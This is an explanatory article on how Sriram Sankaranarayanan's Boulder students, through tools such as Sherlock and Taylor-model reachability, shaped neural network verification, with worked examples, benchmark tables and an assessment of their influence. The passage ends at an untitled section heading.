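# Sriram Sankaranarayanan's students and their influence on neural network verification

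## The Boulder group, its students and the problem they worked on

Sriram Sankaranarayanan is a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder who works on proving that software-controlled machines behave as their designers intend. He earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2005 under Zohar Manna and Henny Sipma, worked as a researcher at NEC Laboratories in Princeton, New Jersey, and joined the Boulder faculty in 2009. He has chaired the computer science department since July 2026. His CU Boulder profile lists applications to artificial pancreas systems for type 1 diabetes, robot control algorithms, and interactions between people and autonomous systems. Because failures in such systems can kill people, his group looks for proofs rather than relying on good test results.

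Neural networks make those proofs harder to get. An engineer can usually explain why a hand-written controller works, but nobody can read a trained network's behaviour off the long list of numbers that defines it. In their 2018 poster *Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan pointed out that drones, self-driving cars and medical devices already used such networks, and that testing "can barely scratch the set of behaviors". Their example was a network that predicts a patient's blood glucose three hours ahead from the present glucose level and insulin dose. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about what such a network does over a whole range of inputs, including those nobody has tested.

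### A network that steers a car

Two numbers describe the state of a car on a straight road: *y*, its distance to the left of the lane's centre, and *θ*, how far its nose points to the left. In suitable units, both start between −1 and 1, and the car drifts left at the rate *θ*, so d*y*/d*t* = *θ*. A neural network takes *y* and *θ* as inputs and outputs a steering command *u*, which turns the nose at the rate d*θ*/d*t* = *u*.

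The network here is a ReLU network: a feedforward neural network (signals pass from input to output and never loop back) whose units compute max(*z*, 0), where *z* is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Two units are enough for a sensible steering law. Writing *s* for *y* + *θ*, let

*u* = 1 − max(*s* + 1, 0) + max(*s* − 1, 0).

For *s* between −1 and 1 this gives *u* = −*s*, so the car steers back towards the centre in proportion to its error. Outside that range the command stays at its limit, −1 (hard right) or 1 (hard left). A graph of *u* against *s* therefore has three straight pieces. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way, but the number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of units. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, roughly 10⁹⁰. Not all of them can occur, but there are still far too many to check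 one at a time.

Over all the starting states, the network can issue any command from −1 to 1. A quick way to estimate this range is to bound each unit separately. Since *s* lies between −2 and 2, the first unit's value lies between 0 and 3 and the second's between 0 and 1, and combining the worst cases puts *u* between −2 and 2. That interval is an overapproximation, a set guaranteed to contain every value that can occur and possibly some that cannot. For example, *u* cannot be 2, because that would need the first unit at 0, which requires *s* ≤ −1, and the second at 1, which requires *s* = 2.

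An overapproximation includes every output the network can produce, so a safety proof based on it is sound. If the steering gear tolerates commands up to 2.5, the loose interval is enough to prove that the network never damages it. If the gear tolerates only 1.5, the network is still harmless, but proving it requires a tighter calculation, which is usually slower. Much of the research on verifying networks is about this tradeoff between tightness and time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods for questions of this type, which concern only how a network's outputs relate to its inputs.

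Whether the car stays on the road also depends on how the car moves. *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia, 2019) sets out the standard vocabulary. The plant is the physical system, here the car with its two equations of motion. The policy is the rule that maps each state to a command, here the network. Together they form the closed loop, in which each command changes the state and the new state determines the next command. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time, from a given set of starting states.

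The edge of the road is at *y* = 2, and the task is to find where the car can be at time 1. The worst start is the corner *y* = 1, *θ* = 1, where the car is already well to the left and heading further left. The network steers hard right throughout, and the car is pointing straight ahead again at time 1. By then *y* has reached only 1.5, so the car stays on the road.

Even the network's exact output range is not enough to prove this, because it drops the link between each state and the command the network gives there. A proof that uses only the fact that *u* lies between −1 and 1 has to allow for hard left from that same corner, which gives *y* = 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5, well off the road. The looser interval, −2 to 2, gives 3.

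Any calculation that uses only the network's output range has this weakness. If the sign of the output were flipped, so that the network steered left when it should steer right, the range would still be exactly −1 to 1, but the car would actually reach 2.5. The range therefore can't distinguish the two networks. A statement relating inputs to outputs, such as "whenever *s* is at least 1, the command is −1", could distinguish them, but somebody would still have to combine it with the equations of motion. Over a longer drive, they would have to do so repeatedly, each time starting from a set that the previous overapproximation had already enlarged.

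Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that verifying non-trivial properties of nonlinear systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every such question correctly. A tool can overapproximate the system's behavior and sometimes fail to reach a verdict, or it can search for a failure and stop after a while. They took the second approach for the policies in their paper, which were weighted sums of fixed functions and not neural networks. After a million or more trials without a failure, they declared that the policy "likely satisfies" its goal, which is useful to an engineer but is not a proof.

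### The four students

Souradeep Dutta is the student whose doctoral work dealt most directly with neural networks. He studied instrumentation and electronics engineering at Jadavpur University in India, moved to the United States in 2016, and earned his doctorate at Boulder in electrical, computer and energy engineering. His papers from those years are about using the tool Sherlock to bound a network's outputs, and about checking systems that have a network in the loop. According to *Trustworthy AI* (2023), a profile from the PRECISE Center, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for embedded computing, he joined the centre in 2020 as a postdoctoral researcher under Insup Lee. He is now an assistant professor at the University of British Columbia. The title and date of his dissertation are unconfirmed.

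Dutta has since expanded his research from checking finished networks to building ones that are easier to trust. The University of British Columbia's profile, *Souradeep Dutta*, describes his work on learning efficiently from data and assuring the resulting models, with applications in robotics and medical devices. At Penn, he had already developed "memory classifiers", a two-stage method that he and his colleagues used to classify electrocardiograms more robustly.

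Hadi Ravanbakhsh wrote his dissertation, *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design*, on building controllers that are correct from the start and so need no checking afterwards. The method searches for a controller together with a certificate, a function of the system's state whose properties prove that the system is stable, stays safe or reaches its goal. By February 2019 he was at the University of California, Berkeley, in the group that developed a software toolkit for analysing systems with machine-learning components, including neural networks (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019, *VERIFAI*). He was still writing with Sankaranarayanan that March. His career after Berkeley is unclear.

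Aleksandar Chakarov came to Boulder from Bard College and finished in 2016 with the dissertation *Deductive Verification of Infinite-State Stochastic Systems using Martingales*. It is about systems with randomness, such as a program that flips coins or a thermostat subject to noise, rather than neural networks. It gives rules for proving that such a system will, with probability 1, reach a set of target states, stay there for good once it has arrived, or keep coming back. The proofs use martingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value equals their present one, and supermartingales, whose expected next value is no higher than the present one.

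According to Chakarov's web page, he accepted a research position at Phase Change Software, a company in Golden, Colorado, in January 2017. He seems to have moved to Amazon later, probably by November 2021, the date of *Better Counterexamples for Dafny Artifact* (2021), software from Amazon Web Services and Tufts University that accompanies a paper he co-wrote. An Aleks Chakarov is also the first-listed author of *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025), which describes a much larger Amazon project. The name and field make it fairly safe to infer that he is the Boulder graduate. The team spent four years rebuilding the authorization engine of Amazon Web Services, which runs a billion times per second. They wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language built for verification, and put it into service in 2024. The project verified ordinary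 software rather than neural networks, so it is weak evidence of influence on neural network verification.

Yi Chou worked on monitoring, which means predicting whether a running system will fail. Chou's dissertation title and date, and any later posts, are unconfirmed.

### Collaborators, and who gets the credit

Several people whose names recur in this work were not Sankaranarayanan's students. Xin Chen, the main developer of Flow*, a tool that computes reachable sets, took his doctorate at RWTH Aachen in Germany. Susmit Jha and Ashish Tiwari were at SRI International, the Californian research institute, where they co-advised Dutta in the summer of 2017. SRI International's page *Souradeep Dutta* lists three papers that Dutta, Jha, Tiwari and Sankaranarayanan wrote together: one on bounding the outputs of deep networks, one on learning and verifying controllers that are neural networks,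 and one presenting Sherlock as a tool, with Taisa Kushner as a fifth author. Sherlock is therefore a joint product of Boulder and SRI.

These researchers belonged to a small circle. Jha wrote his dissertation, *Towards Automated System Synthesis Using SCIDUCTION* (2011), at Berkeley under Sanjit Seshia, with whom Ravanbakhsh later worked. Jha and Sankaranarayanan were still publishing together in 2025, on neural networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations. When members of this circle adopt one another's ideas, that is weaker evidence of the ideas' reach than when outsiders adopt them.

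### Four kinds of evidence of influence

A citation is the weakest evidence of influence. It takes one line to write, and many citations are included only to map the area or satisfy a reviewer. A paper cited in a string of ten references may not have affected the work that cites it. A survey that explains a method step by step is stronger evidence, since its authors at least thought the method worth explaining, but they may not have used it.

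Using a tool as a baseline takes more effort, because other researchers have to install it, run it on their own problems and report its results beside theirs. The tool must therefore work outside the laboratory that made it and count as a serious competitor. But authors like baselines they can beat, so a tool that is repeatedly the slowest in other people's comparisons has influenced the field mostly as something to outperform.

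Benchmarks can stay in use longer than the tools published with them. A benchmark for a network alone consists of the network, a set of inputs and a property to prove, while one for a closed loop also includes the equations of motion, the starting states and the states to avoid. Researchers who reuse a benchmark accept its makers' definition of the problem, and their results become comparable on those terms. In a young field, researchers reuse the first published examples partly because they have few others.

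The strongest evidence of influence is a later method that runs the earlier method's code or takes over a step of its procedure, and that would not work as described without the borrowed part. Checking this requires reading the algorithm itself, because researchers can write "inspired by" without using the earlier method. It also requires checking dates, since two groups can reach the same idea separately, and author lists. For example, CU Boulder's list of the group's publications includes a 2025 paper by Masoumeh Ghanbarpour, Guillaume Berger and Sankaranarayanan that uses supermartingales to keep randomly disturbed systems safe. It continues the line of work that includes Chakarov's dissertation, but it comes from the same laboratory. Similar work would count as influence on the field only if it came from a group with no author in common with Boulder.

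## Sherlock: bounding the outputs of a neural network

Range analysis computes an interval that contains every output of a network over a given set of inputs. For the steering network above, −2 to 2 is correct but loose, and the exact interval is −1 to 1. In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) presented a method that gets as close to the exact interval as the user asks, and a tool called Sherlock that implements it. They revised the paper for the NASA Formal Methods symposium in April 2018 under the title *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*.

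Sherlock takes a ReLU network that computes a function *F*, a set *P* of inputs, and a tolerance δ greater than 0. The set *P* must be a bounded region described by linear inequalities, such as a box. Sherlock returns an interval [*ℓ*, *u*] that contains *F*(*x*) for every *x* in *P*. The upper bound *u* may exceed the maximum of *F* over *P* by at most δ, and *ℓ* may fall below the minimum by at most δ. Without this condition, any sufficiently wide interval would count as a solution. Sherlock computes *ℓ* by the same procedure as *u*, with the signs reversed, so only the upper bound needs explaining.

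In the preprint, Dutta and colleagues applied Sherlock to a network that classifies handwritten digits by giving each of the ten possible labels a score. They took an image of a 5 and allowed a range of changes to a block of 5 by 10 pixels in its top left corner. Sherlock bounded the score for "5" between 9.62 and 13.4 and showed that no other label could score above 5.71, so none of the allowed changes can alter the label.

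### A ReLU unit as a set of linear constraints

Sherlock hands part of the work to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU unit isn't linear, but a single extra variable gets round this. Let *a* be the weighted sum entering the unit, *z* its output, *t* a variable that must be 0 or 1, and *M* a large constant. The constraints are

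*z* ≥ *a*,  *z* ≥ 0,  *z* ≤ *a* + *Mt*,  *z* ≤ *M*(1 − *t*).

If *t* = 0, the first and third constraints force *z* = *a*, and the unit is on. If *t* = 1, the second and fourth force *z* = 0, and the unit is off. *M* must be at least as large as the magnitude of any value *a* can take, or the constraints would exclude values the network can produce. Sherlock picks *M* with a quick interval calculation. With one *t* for every unit, the constraints describe the whole network exactly, and maximising its output becomes a MILP.

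A function small enough to work by hand is

*F*(*x*) = max(−*x*, 0) + 2·max(*x* − 1, 0), for *x* between −1 and 2.

The function falls from 1 at *x* = −1 to 0 at *x* = 0, stays there until *x* = 1, and rises to its maximum of 2 at *x* = 2. Both weighted sums lie between −2 and 1, so *M* = 2 is large enough.

The solver first lets each *t* take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program that computers can solve quickly. The maximum of this relaxed problem is 3, at *x* = 2, with *t* = ¼ for the second unit. A unit must be either on or off, so 3 is only an upper bound. The solver then branches on the second unit. With that unit on, the relaxed maximum is 2 and every *t* is a whole number, so *F* does reach 2. With it off, the relaxed maximum is 1.5. This is below 2, so the solver drops that branch without splitting on the first unit.

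This method is called branch and bound. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi, which Sherlock uses, also add constraints that exclude fractional solutions. In the worst case, the number of branches still doubles with each unit. The main way to limit this growth is to find a high value of *F* early, because the solver can then discard every branch whose relaxed maximum is below that value.

### The search and its guarantee

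Sherlock finds those high values by gradient ascent, moving the input in the direction in which the output rises fastest. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a region with flat faces, and *F* is linear inside it. A linear program without whole-number variables can therefore find the point in the region where *F* is highest. Sherlock moves to that point, nudges it at random into a neighbouring region, and repeats until the gains or the steps become too small or it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

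With δ = 0.05, the example search starts at *x* = −0.5, where *F* = 0.5. For all *x* up to 0, the first unit is on and the second is off. *F* increases to the left, so the search moves to *x* = −1, the edge of the permitted inputs, where *F* = 1. It stops at this local maximum, although *F* is higher elsewhere in the permitted range.

The solver now has a narrower task than finding the maximum. It searches for any input where *F* is at least 1.05, the current value plus δ, and stops at the first one it finds. Every *x* from 1.525 to 2 qualifies. Suppose the solver returns *x* = 1.6, where *F* = 1.2. Gradient ascent resumes from there and reaches *x* = 2, where *F* = 2. The solver then searches with a threshold of 2.05. It branches as before and gets relaxed maxima of 2 and 1.5. Both are below 2.05, so no input qualifies, and Sherlock returns 2.05.

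The loop must end because each time the solver succeeds, the best value found rises by at least δ, and that value can never exceed the true maximum. In the example, the climb from 0.5 to 2 allows at most 30 successes, and it took one. When the loop ends, the solver has shown that no input reaches *u*, so *u* is at least the true maximum. And *u* is exactly δ more than a value the network actually produced, which can't be above the true maximum, so *u* overshoots by at most δ. The argument assumes that the solver never overlooks a qualifying input. The guarantee holds even if gradient ascent performs badly, though the procedure may then take longer.

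### Results on 16 networks

In their 2018 paper, Dutta and colleagues tested Sherlock on 16 networks of 100 to 6,845 units, with δ = 0.05. The smallest networks approximate known functions of two variables. Each of the others chains together copies of a controller network and a network that models the physical system, to represent several steps of the closed loop. They compared Sherlock with Gurobi solving the full MILP in one go, and with Reluplex, the best-known verifier at the time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had built Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLU units directly.

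Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, in *Sherlock*, a later overview of the tool, reprinted the results. These are the processor times on a single core for ten of the networks:

| Units | Layers | Sherlock | Plain MILP | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.9 s | 0.8 s | 1 min 50 s |
| 500 | 1 | 2 s | 2.9 s | 15 min 59 s |
| 778 | 8 | 12.5 s | 4.3 s | failed |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 min 20 s | 35.6 s | 1 h 6 min |
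| 1,527 | 9 | 56 s | 2 min 11 s | failed |
| 2,292 | 14 | 8 min 11 s | 1 h 1 min | failed |
| 2,340 | 26 | 17 min 12 s | 18 min 58 s | failed |
| 3,057 | 19 | 1 h 7 min | 15 h 1 min | failed |
| 3,822 | 24 | 5 h 57 min | timed out | failed |
| 6,845 | 127 | 3 min 27 s | timed out | failed |

Sherlock was faster than the plain MILP on all six networks with more than 1,000 units. Of the ten smaller ones, it was faster on two and slower on eight, though never slower by more than a minute. This fits the paper's analysis, in which local search saves time only when the branches it eliminates would have taken longer to explore than the search itself. Small networks have few branches to eliminate. The paper states that Sherlock also explored fewer branches on all six of the largest networks, but its table shows one exception. On the 2,340-unit network, Sherlock explored about 24,000 branches and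 the plain MILP about 19,000.

The most striking result, for the 6,845-unit network, is the least informative because the first local search happened to find the true maximum, and solving the relaxed problem confirmed it without any branching. The 3,822-unit network, which took nearly six hours, gives a better idea of how long a large problem can take. Running the same problem on 23 cores did not reduce the total computation, which came to more than 72 hours of processor time. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to parallel threads exploring branches that a single thread would have skipped.

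Reluplex had the easier task, since it only had to confirm the interval that Sherlock had found. It did so for six networks and stopped with an internal error on the other ten. The six completed runs, in which Reluplex was far slower, are better evidence than the errors, which have more to do with an early prototype than with its method. Katz and colleagues had reported the opposite, that Reluplex far outperformed general-purpose linear solvers, but they used different networks, which Dutta and colleagues couldn't obtain.

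Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to analyze. In the preprint, Dutta and colleagues also tested networks with random weights, 100 of each kind, with a limit of 20 minutes. Sherlock finished 64 and Reluplex 12 of the networks with five inputs, eight layers of ten units, and about half of the weights set to zero. Neither tool finished any of the networks with ten inputs, five layers of 50 units, and the same share of zero weights. Yet Sherlock needed less than ten minutes for a trained network with 1,500 units.

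### Earlier encodings and the artificial pancreas

The 2018 paper acknowledges that its encoding was not new. Using a 0-or-1 variable to describe a piecewise linear function is a textbook technique. Alessio Lomuscio and Lalit Maganti had already applied it to ReLU networks in 2017, and so had Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake, who used it to test whether small changes to an image can fool a classifier. Both pairs passed the whole problem to an off-the-shelf solver. Sherlock's contribution was to alternate between gradient ascent and a solver with a modest target. The table shows that this was much faster on some big networks but no faster on most small ones.

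The group soon applied the tool to the artificial pancreas, a device that measures a patient's blood glucose and doses insulin automatically. Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan trained a network to predict glucose an hour ahead from three hours of glucose and insulin readings taken every five minutes. They used Sherlock's techniques to find which insulin doses would keep the predicted glucose within the healthy range. They say the resulting controller performs much better than the state of the art. The guarantee covers only the network's predictions, and a patient's actual glucose can differ from them.

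Sherlock can also serve as one component in the analysis of a closed loop, which is where its longest-lasting use lies.

### Reception

A June 2026 copy of CU Boulder's publication record lists 175 citations for Dutta and colleagues (2018). Xiaowei Huang and colleagues described the method in a 2018 survey of the safety and trustworthiness of deep networks. Liu, Arnon and colleagues went further in their 2019 survey and wrote their own implementation, so that readers could run it alongside competing methods.

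Researchers outside Boulder also worked on the problem. In 2019 Pavithra Prabhakar and Zahra Rahimi Afzal published a method for output range analysis that merges units to produce a smaller network with intervals for weights. The smaller network's output range contains the original's, and a MILP solver computes it. Their method gives up some precision for speed, whereas Sherlock keeps precision at δ however long that takes.

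### Bound propagation takes over

The strongest verifiers now compute most of their bounds without a MILP solver. They still branch on whether a unit is on or off, but they bound each branch using bound propagation, which takes less computation. This method replaces a ReLU unit with two straight lines, one above its graph and one below, and carries the lines through the network by simple arithmetic.

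The command of the steering network from the previous section is *u* = 1 − max(*s* + 1, 0) + max(*s* − 1, 0), with *s* between −2 and 2. An upper bound on *u* needs a line below the first unit's graph and a line above the second's. The line (*s* + 2)/4 lies above the second unit's graph, and any line α(*s* + 1) with α between 0 and 1 lies below the first's. Setting α = 1 gives a bound of 2, no better than bounding each unit separately. With α = ¼, the terms in *s* cancel and the bound drops to 1.25, which is within the limit of the steering gear that tolerates commands up to 1.5.

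Branching removes the remaining slack. If the first unit is on, *s* is at least −1, and redrawing the line above the second unit for this shorter range lowers the bound to exactly 1. If the first unit is off, *u* equals 1 throughout.

α,β-CROWN, a verifier whose team is based at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, automates both steps. It tunes slopes such as α by gradient ascent, and it uses a technique from Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, to carry the on-off decisions through the propagation. The arithmetic suits graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound many branches at once.

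Results from the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) show the change. MILP tools did well in the first edition, which was unranked. SAIL (2020), Lomuscio's group at Imperial College London, reported that its MILP-based tool Venus was among the top performers on several benchmarks. Every team used CPUs that year. By 2022 the top three tools all used GPUs and branch and bound, according to Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*. α,β-CROWN won every edition from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues in *Clip-and-Verify*. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools seemed to be converging on α,β-CROWN's approach.

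It won again in July 2026, against twelve other tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. One set of problems comes from the aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues first tested Reluplex. Some of those checks originally took days, but the organisers now allow 116 seconds for each. Another set uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

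Verifiers still use MILP solving as a supporting technique. α,β-CROWN falls back on it for smaller networks, after bound propagation has narrowed the range of each unit, and uses the formulation from Tjeng and colleagues. A team at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it also includes a MILP solver.

Several entrants divide their work in a way that more closely resembles Sherlock. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, first uses gradients to search for an input that violates the property, and tries to prove the property only if the search fails. It settled 1,551 problems in the main track without any branching. Sherlock pairs a quick gradient search with an exhaustive proof in much the same way. But the gradient searches in these tools come from research on fooling image classifiers, and the competition reports contain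 no evidence that the entrants took the idea from Boulder.

Sherlock is not among the 2025 or 2026 entrants, or the seven tools listed in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). It is unconfirmed whether Sherlock competed in any other year. Since release R2026a of MATLAB, a widely used engineering package, engineers have been able to verify networks by calling α,β-CROWN from it, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates. Dutta and colleagues released Sherlock's code on GitHub, but it is unclear whether anyone still maintains it.

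## Taylor models for systems controlled by a network, and the tools that followed

As the steering example showed, a network's output range doesn't show which command goes with which state, and the resulting error compounds over many steps. For example, a system with one state variable *x* might have the update *x*′ = *x* + *u*, where *x*′ is the next value of *x* and the network computes *u* = −0.5*x*. If *x* starts between −1 and 1, *u* lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An analysis that keeps only this interval must allow for *x* = 1 together with *u* = 0.5, so it puts *x*′ between −1.5 and 1.5, and the state set becomes 1.5 times as wide at every step. An analysis that keeps *u* as a function of *x* gets *x*′ = 0.5*x*, so the width halves at every step. After ten steps, the interval analysis gives a set about 58 times as wide as the original, while the true set is about a thousandth as wide.

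The pairs (*x*, *u*) that can occur lie on a line segment, and the interval analysis replaces the segment with a rectangle around it. This is an example of the wrapping effect, the growth of error when each step of a computation encloses the previous result in a simpler, larger set. It also occurs in systems without a controller. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. If each new box is turned and enclosed in the same way, eight turns bring the original square back to where it began, but the final box is 16 times as wide as the square.

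The Boulder group's first closed-loop method avoided part of this problem. In *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018), Dutta, Jha and colleagues modelled the plant as a ReLU network that maps the current state and command to the next state. Sherlock could then bound the next state of the combined system without losing the link between state and command. Between steps, the method enclosed the reachable states in a polyhedron whose faces point in fixed directions. It worked on systems with two to four state variables, but its proofs apply only to the network model of the plant, and only at discrete times. Engineers usually describe physical systems with differential equations, which need a different tool.

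### Taylor models and Flow*

A Taylor model of a function *f* over a box is a polynomial *p* and an error interval *I* such that *f*(*x*) lies in *p*(*x*) + *I* for every *x* in the box. Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino worked out how to add, multiply and integrate Taylor models so that the result still contains every true value.

Flow*, which Xin Chen, Erika Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan presented in 2013, applies this arithmetic to differential equations. For each short time step, it computes a Taylor model that gives the state as a polynomial in the starting state and the time. These overapproximations form a flowpipe, which contains every state the system can pass through, including those partway through a step.

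The car from the opening section shows the benefit. Suppose the network reads the car's state once and holds its command *u* for one unit of time. From a starting position *y*₀ and heading *θ*₀, the car's position at time *t* is *y*₀ + *θ*₀*t* + *ut*²/2. The network's command depends only on *s* = *y*₀ + *θ*₀, which lies between −2 and 2, and over that range it stays within ⅓ of −⅔*s*. So −⅔*s* with an error interval of ±⅓ is a Taylor model of the network. Substituting it into the formula puts the position at time 1 within ⅙ of ⅔*s*, so it is at most 1.5. Using only the network's output range gave a bound of 2.5, past the edge of the road at 2. The same substitution shows that *y* is at most 1.5 at all earlier times, so a single straight line is enough to prove that the car stays on the road throughout, even though it fits the network rather badly.

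### Fitting a polynomial to the network

Finding such a line by hand is impossible for a network with hundreds of units. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, automated the job. Each time the network reads the state, their method goes through four steps:

1. Flow* supplies a Taylor model of the states the system can be in.
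2. The method samples states from this set, runs the network on them, and fits a polynomial to the results by regression.
3. It computes an error interval that covers the gap between the polynomial and the network over the whole set.
4. Flow* takes the polynomial plus the error interval as the command and extends the flowpipe to the next reading.

The third step is the hard one because regression gives no guarantee between the samples. Finding the largest gap between the polynomial and the network exactly would require an optimisation with both whole-number variables and nonlinear terms, which current solvers can't handle even for a tiny network. The method therefore replaces the polynomial with linear pieces that stay within a chosen distance ε of it. It picks a point, takes the tangent there, and expands a box around the point for as long as interval arithmetic confirms that the tangent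 is close enough. It repeats this in the remaining region until the boxes cover the whole set. For example, five tangents, each covering a width of 0.4, stay within 0.04 of the polynomial *x*² between −1 and 1.

With only linear pieces left, the problem is a MILP. One 0-or-1 variable per piece selects the piece that applies, and the network has the same encoding as in Sherlock. Sherlock's combination of local search and solver calls then finds an interval that contains the difference between the network and the pieces. Widening this interval by ε on both sides makes it also contain the difference between the network and the polynomial.

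An exact method would switch equations whenever the state enters a new linear region of the network, but a network can have far too many regions. The fitted polynomial only has to be valid near the current states, which keeps the problem small. In the reported experiments, no control step needed more than 156 linear pieces.

### TORA, the quadrotor and the method's limits

The paper's main example is TORA, a cart on a spring that is steadied by swinging a weighted arm. It has four state variables, which a network with 300 neurons takes as input once per unit of time. Dutta and colleagues first combined Flow* with Sherlock's output intervals, starting from a box only 0.01 wide in each direction, and after two control steps the error was too large to continue. With the fitted polynomials, the flowpipe covered 20 control steps from the same box, and also from a box ten times as wide in each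 direction, which took 36.7 seconds on a laptop. In one sample calculation from the wider box, the fitted polynomial was almost linear, with quadratic coefficients below 0.001, and its error was at most 0.018.

Nine of the ten benchmarks with two to four state variables took 6.5 to 57.4 seconds. The other, a simple model of a car with a 500-unit controller, took 1,081 seconds. Flow*'s work on the differential equations accounted for 98% of that time, and bounding the network's error for less than 1%. The direct combination of Flow* and Sherlock failed on all ten.

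An eleventh benchmark was a quadrotor with 17 state variables, starting from a box at most 0.01 wide. Dutta and colleagues computed its flowpipe up to time 10 but gave no running time. The network's task is easier than the 17 variables suggest, because its command enters only the equation for vertical velocity, while fixed feedback formulas steady the rotation.

The paper notes that a large starting set makes the polynomial fit less accurately or requires a higher-degree polynomial, and that the overapproximation can grow uncontrollably if trajectories spread apart before they converge. Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes helps in such cases, but takes a lot of computation for a large model.

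The group also used failed proofs to improve controllers. *Demo Abstract* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2019) outlined a procedure for when a flowpipe touches an unsafe state. Because this may be a false alarm, the procedure searches for a real trajectory that reaches an unsafe state. If it finds one, it adds the trajectory to the training data and retrains the network. The cycle can end without a network that meets the specification.

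### ReachNN, Verisig and POLAR

*ReachNN*, by Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), appeared within months and describes the Boulder method as the closest work to its own. They kept its step-by-step framework, its use of Flow*, and the idea of a polynomial plus an error interval for the whole network, but switched to Bernstein polynomials. A Bernstein polynomial is a weighted average of a function's values at evenly spaced points, and its error bound requires only a limit on how fast the function can change. ReachNN can therefore handle networks with smooth units, such as sigmoid and tanh, and networks that mix several kinds, while the Boulder tool was limited to ReLU networks.

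This generality made ReachNN slower than Sherlock. On six ReLU networks, both tools proved every property, but ReachNN took 7 to 457 times as long. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the large number of samples needed to bound the error. A 2020 successor, ReachNN*, ran on a GPU and was much faster.

Verisig, from the University of Pennsylvania, was presented at the same April 2019 conference as the Boulder paper but takes a different approach. The slope of the sigmoid function is *σ*(1 − *σ*), where *σ* is its value, so Verisig can rewrite every unit as a differential equation. It then joins the network to the plant and gives the whole system to Flow*. Verisig needs no polynomial fit, but it cannot handle ReLU units, so it can't be compared directly with Sherlock. Verisig 2.0, from 2021, passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer and is also limited to smooth units. Insup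 Lee co-wrote both Verisig papers, and Dutta later worked under him at Penn.

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) extended the layer-by-layer approach to ReLU networks. It builds a small Taylor model for each unit, using a Bernstein polynomial where the unit has a kink. For max(*x*, 0) between −1 and 1, the quadratic Bernstein polynomial is (*x* + 1)²/4. This is never below the true function and exceeds it by at most ¼, at *x* = 0. Lowering the polynomial by ⅛ therefore leaves an error of at most ⅛ in either direction. The method needs no samples of the whole network and no MILP solver.

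Passing a Taylor model through many layers brings back the wrapping effect, because each layer stretches and turns the error box. POLAR counters this with symbolic remainders, a technique that Chen and Sankaranarayanan introduced at Boulder in 2016 for differential equations. For the turning square, this means multiplying all the turns together and drawing a box only at the end, so that after eight turns the box is no larger than the original square. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, symbolic remainders made the final error interval up to eight times narrower.

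The running times on the six ReLU networks come from two rounds of tests on different computers:

| Benchmark | State variables | Sherlock (2019 test) | ReachNN (2019 test) | Sherlock (2021 test) | ReachNN* (2021 test) | POLAR (2021 test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 41 s | 3,184 s | 42 s | 29 s | 13 s |
| 2 | 2 | 3 s | 128 s | 3 s | 5 s | 1 s |
| 3 | 2 | 139 s | 982 s | 143 s | 89 s | 13 s |
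| 4 | 3 | 19 s | 396 s | 21 s | 9 s | 1 s |
| 5 | 3 | 12 s | 5,487 s | 15 s | 117 s | 5 s |
| 6 | 4 | 33 s | 7,842 s | 35 s | 1,130 s | 19 s |

POLAR was faster than Sherlock on all six, by factors of about 2 to 21. Huang and colleagues argue that fitting a polynomial to a whole network cannot work for more than a few inputs, because the samples have to cover the entire input space. The 17-variable quadrotor suggests that this claim is too sweeping, although its tiny starting set made the fit easier.

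These six benchmarks take their equations of motion from the 2019 Boulder paper, with a term altered in one of them. The ReachNN team trained new networks, removed the random disturbances, and shrank most of the starting sets. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) still used the six benchmarks in *POLAR-Express* to test a faster version of POLAR. They considered the whole-network approach "superseded" and did not run Sherlock. Using 12 threads, POLAR-Express verified a 12-variable quadrotor in just under nine minutes. None of the six rival tools in the comparison solved that problem.

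Chen co-wrote the 2019 Boulder paper as well as ReachNN, POLAR and POLAR-Express, so the method spread partly through him, though his co-authors at Northwestern, Boston University and Liverpool had no part in the original work. Verisig is better evidence of outside adoption, but the tool it adopted, Flow*, predates Dutta's doctoral work.

### Methods with other origins

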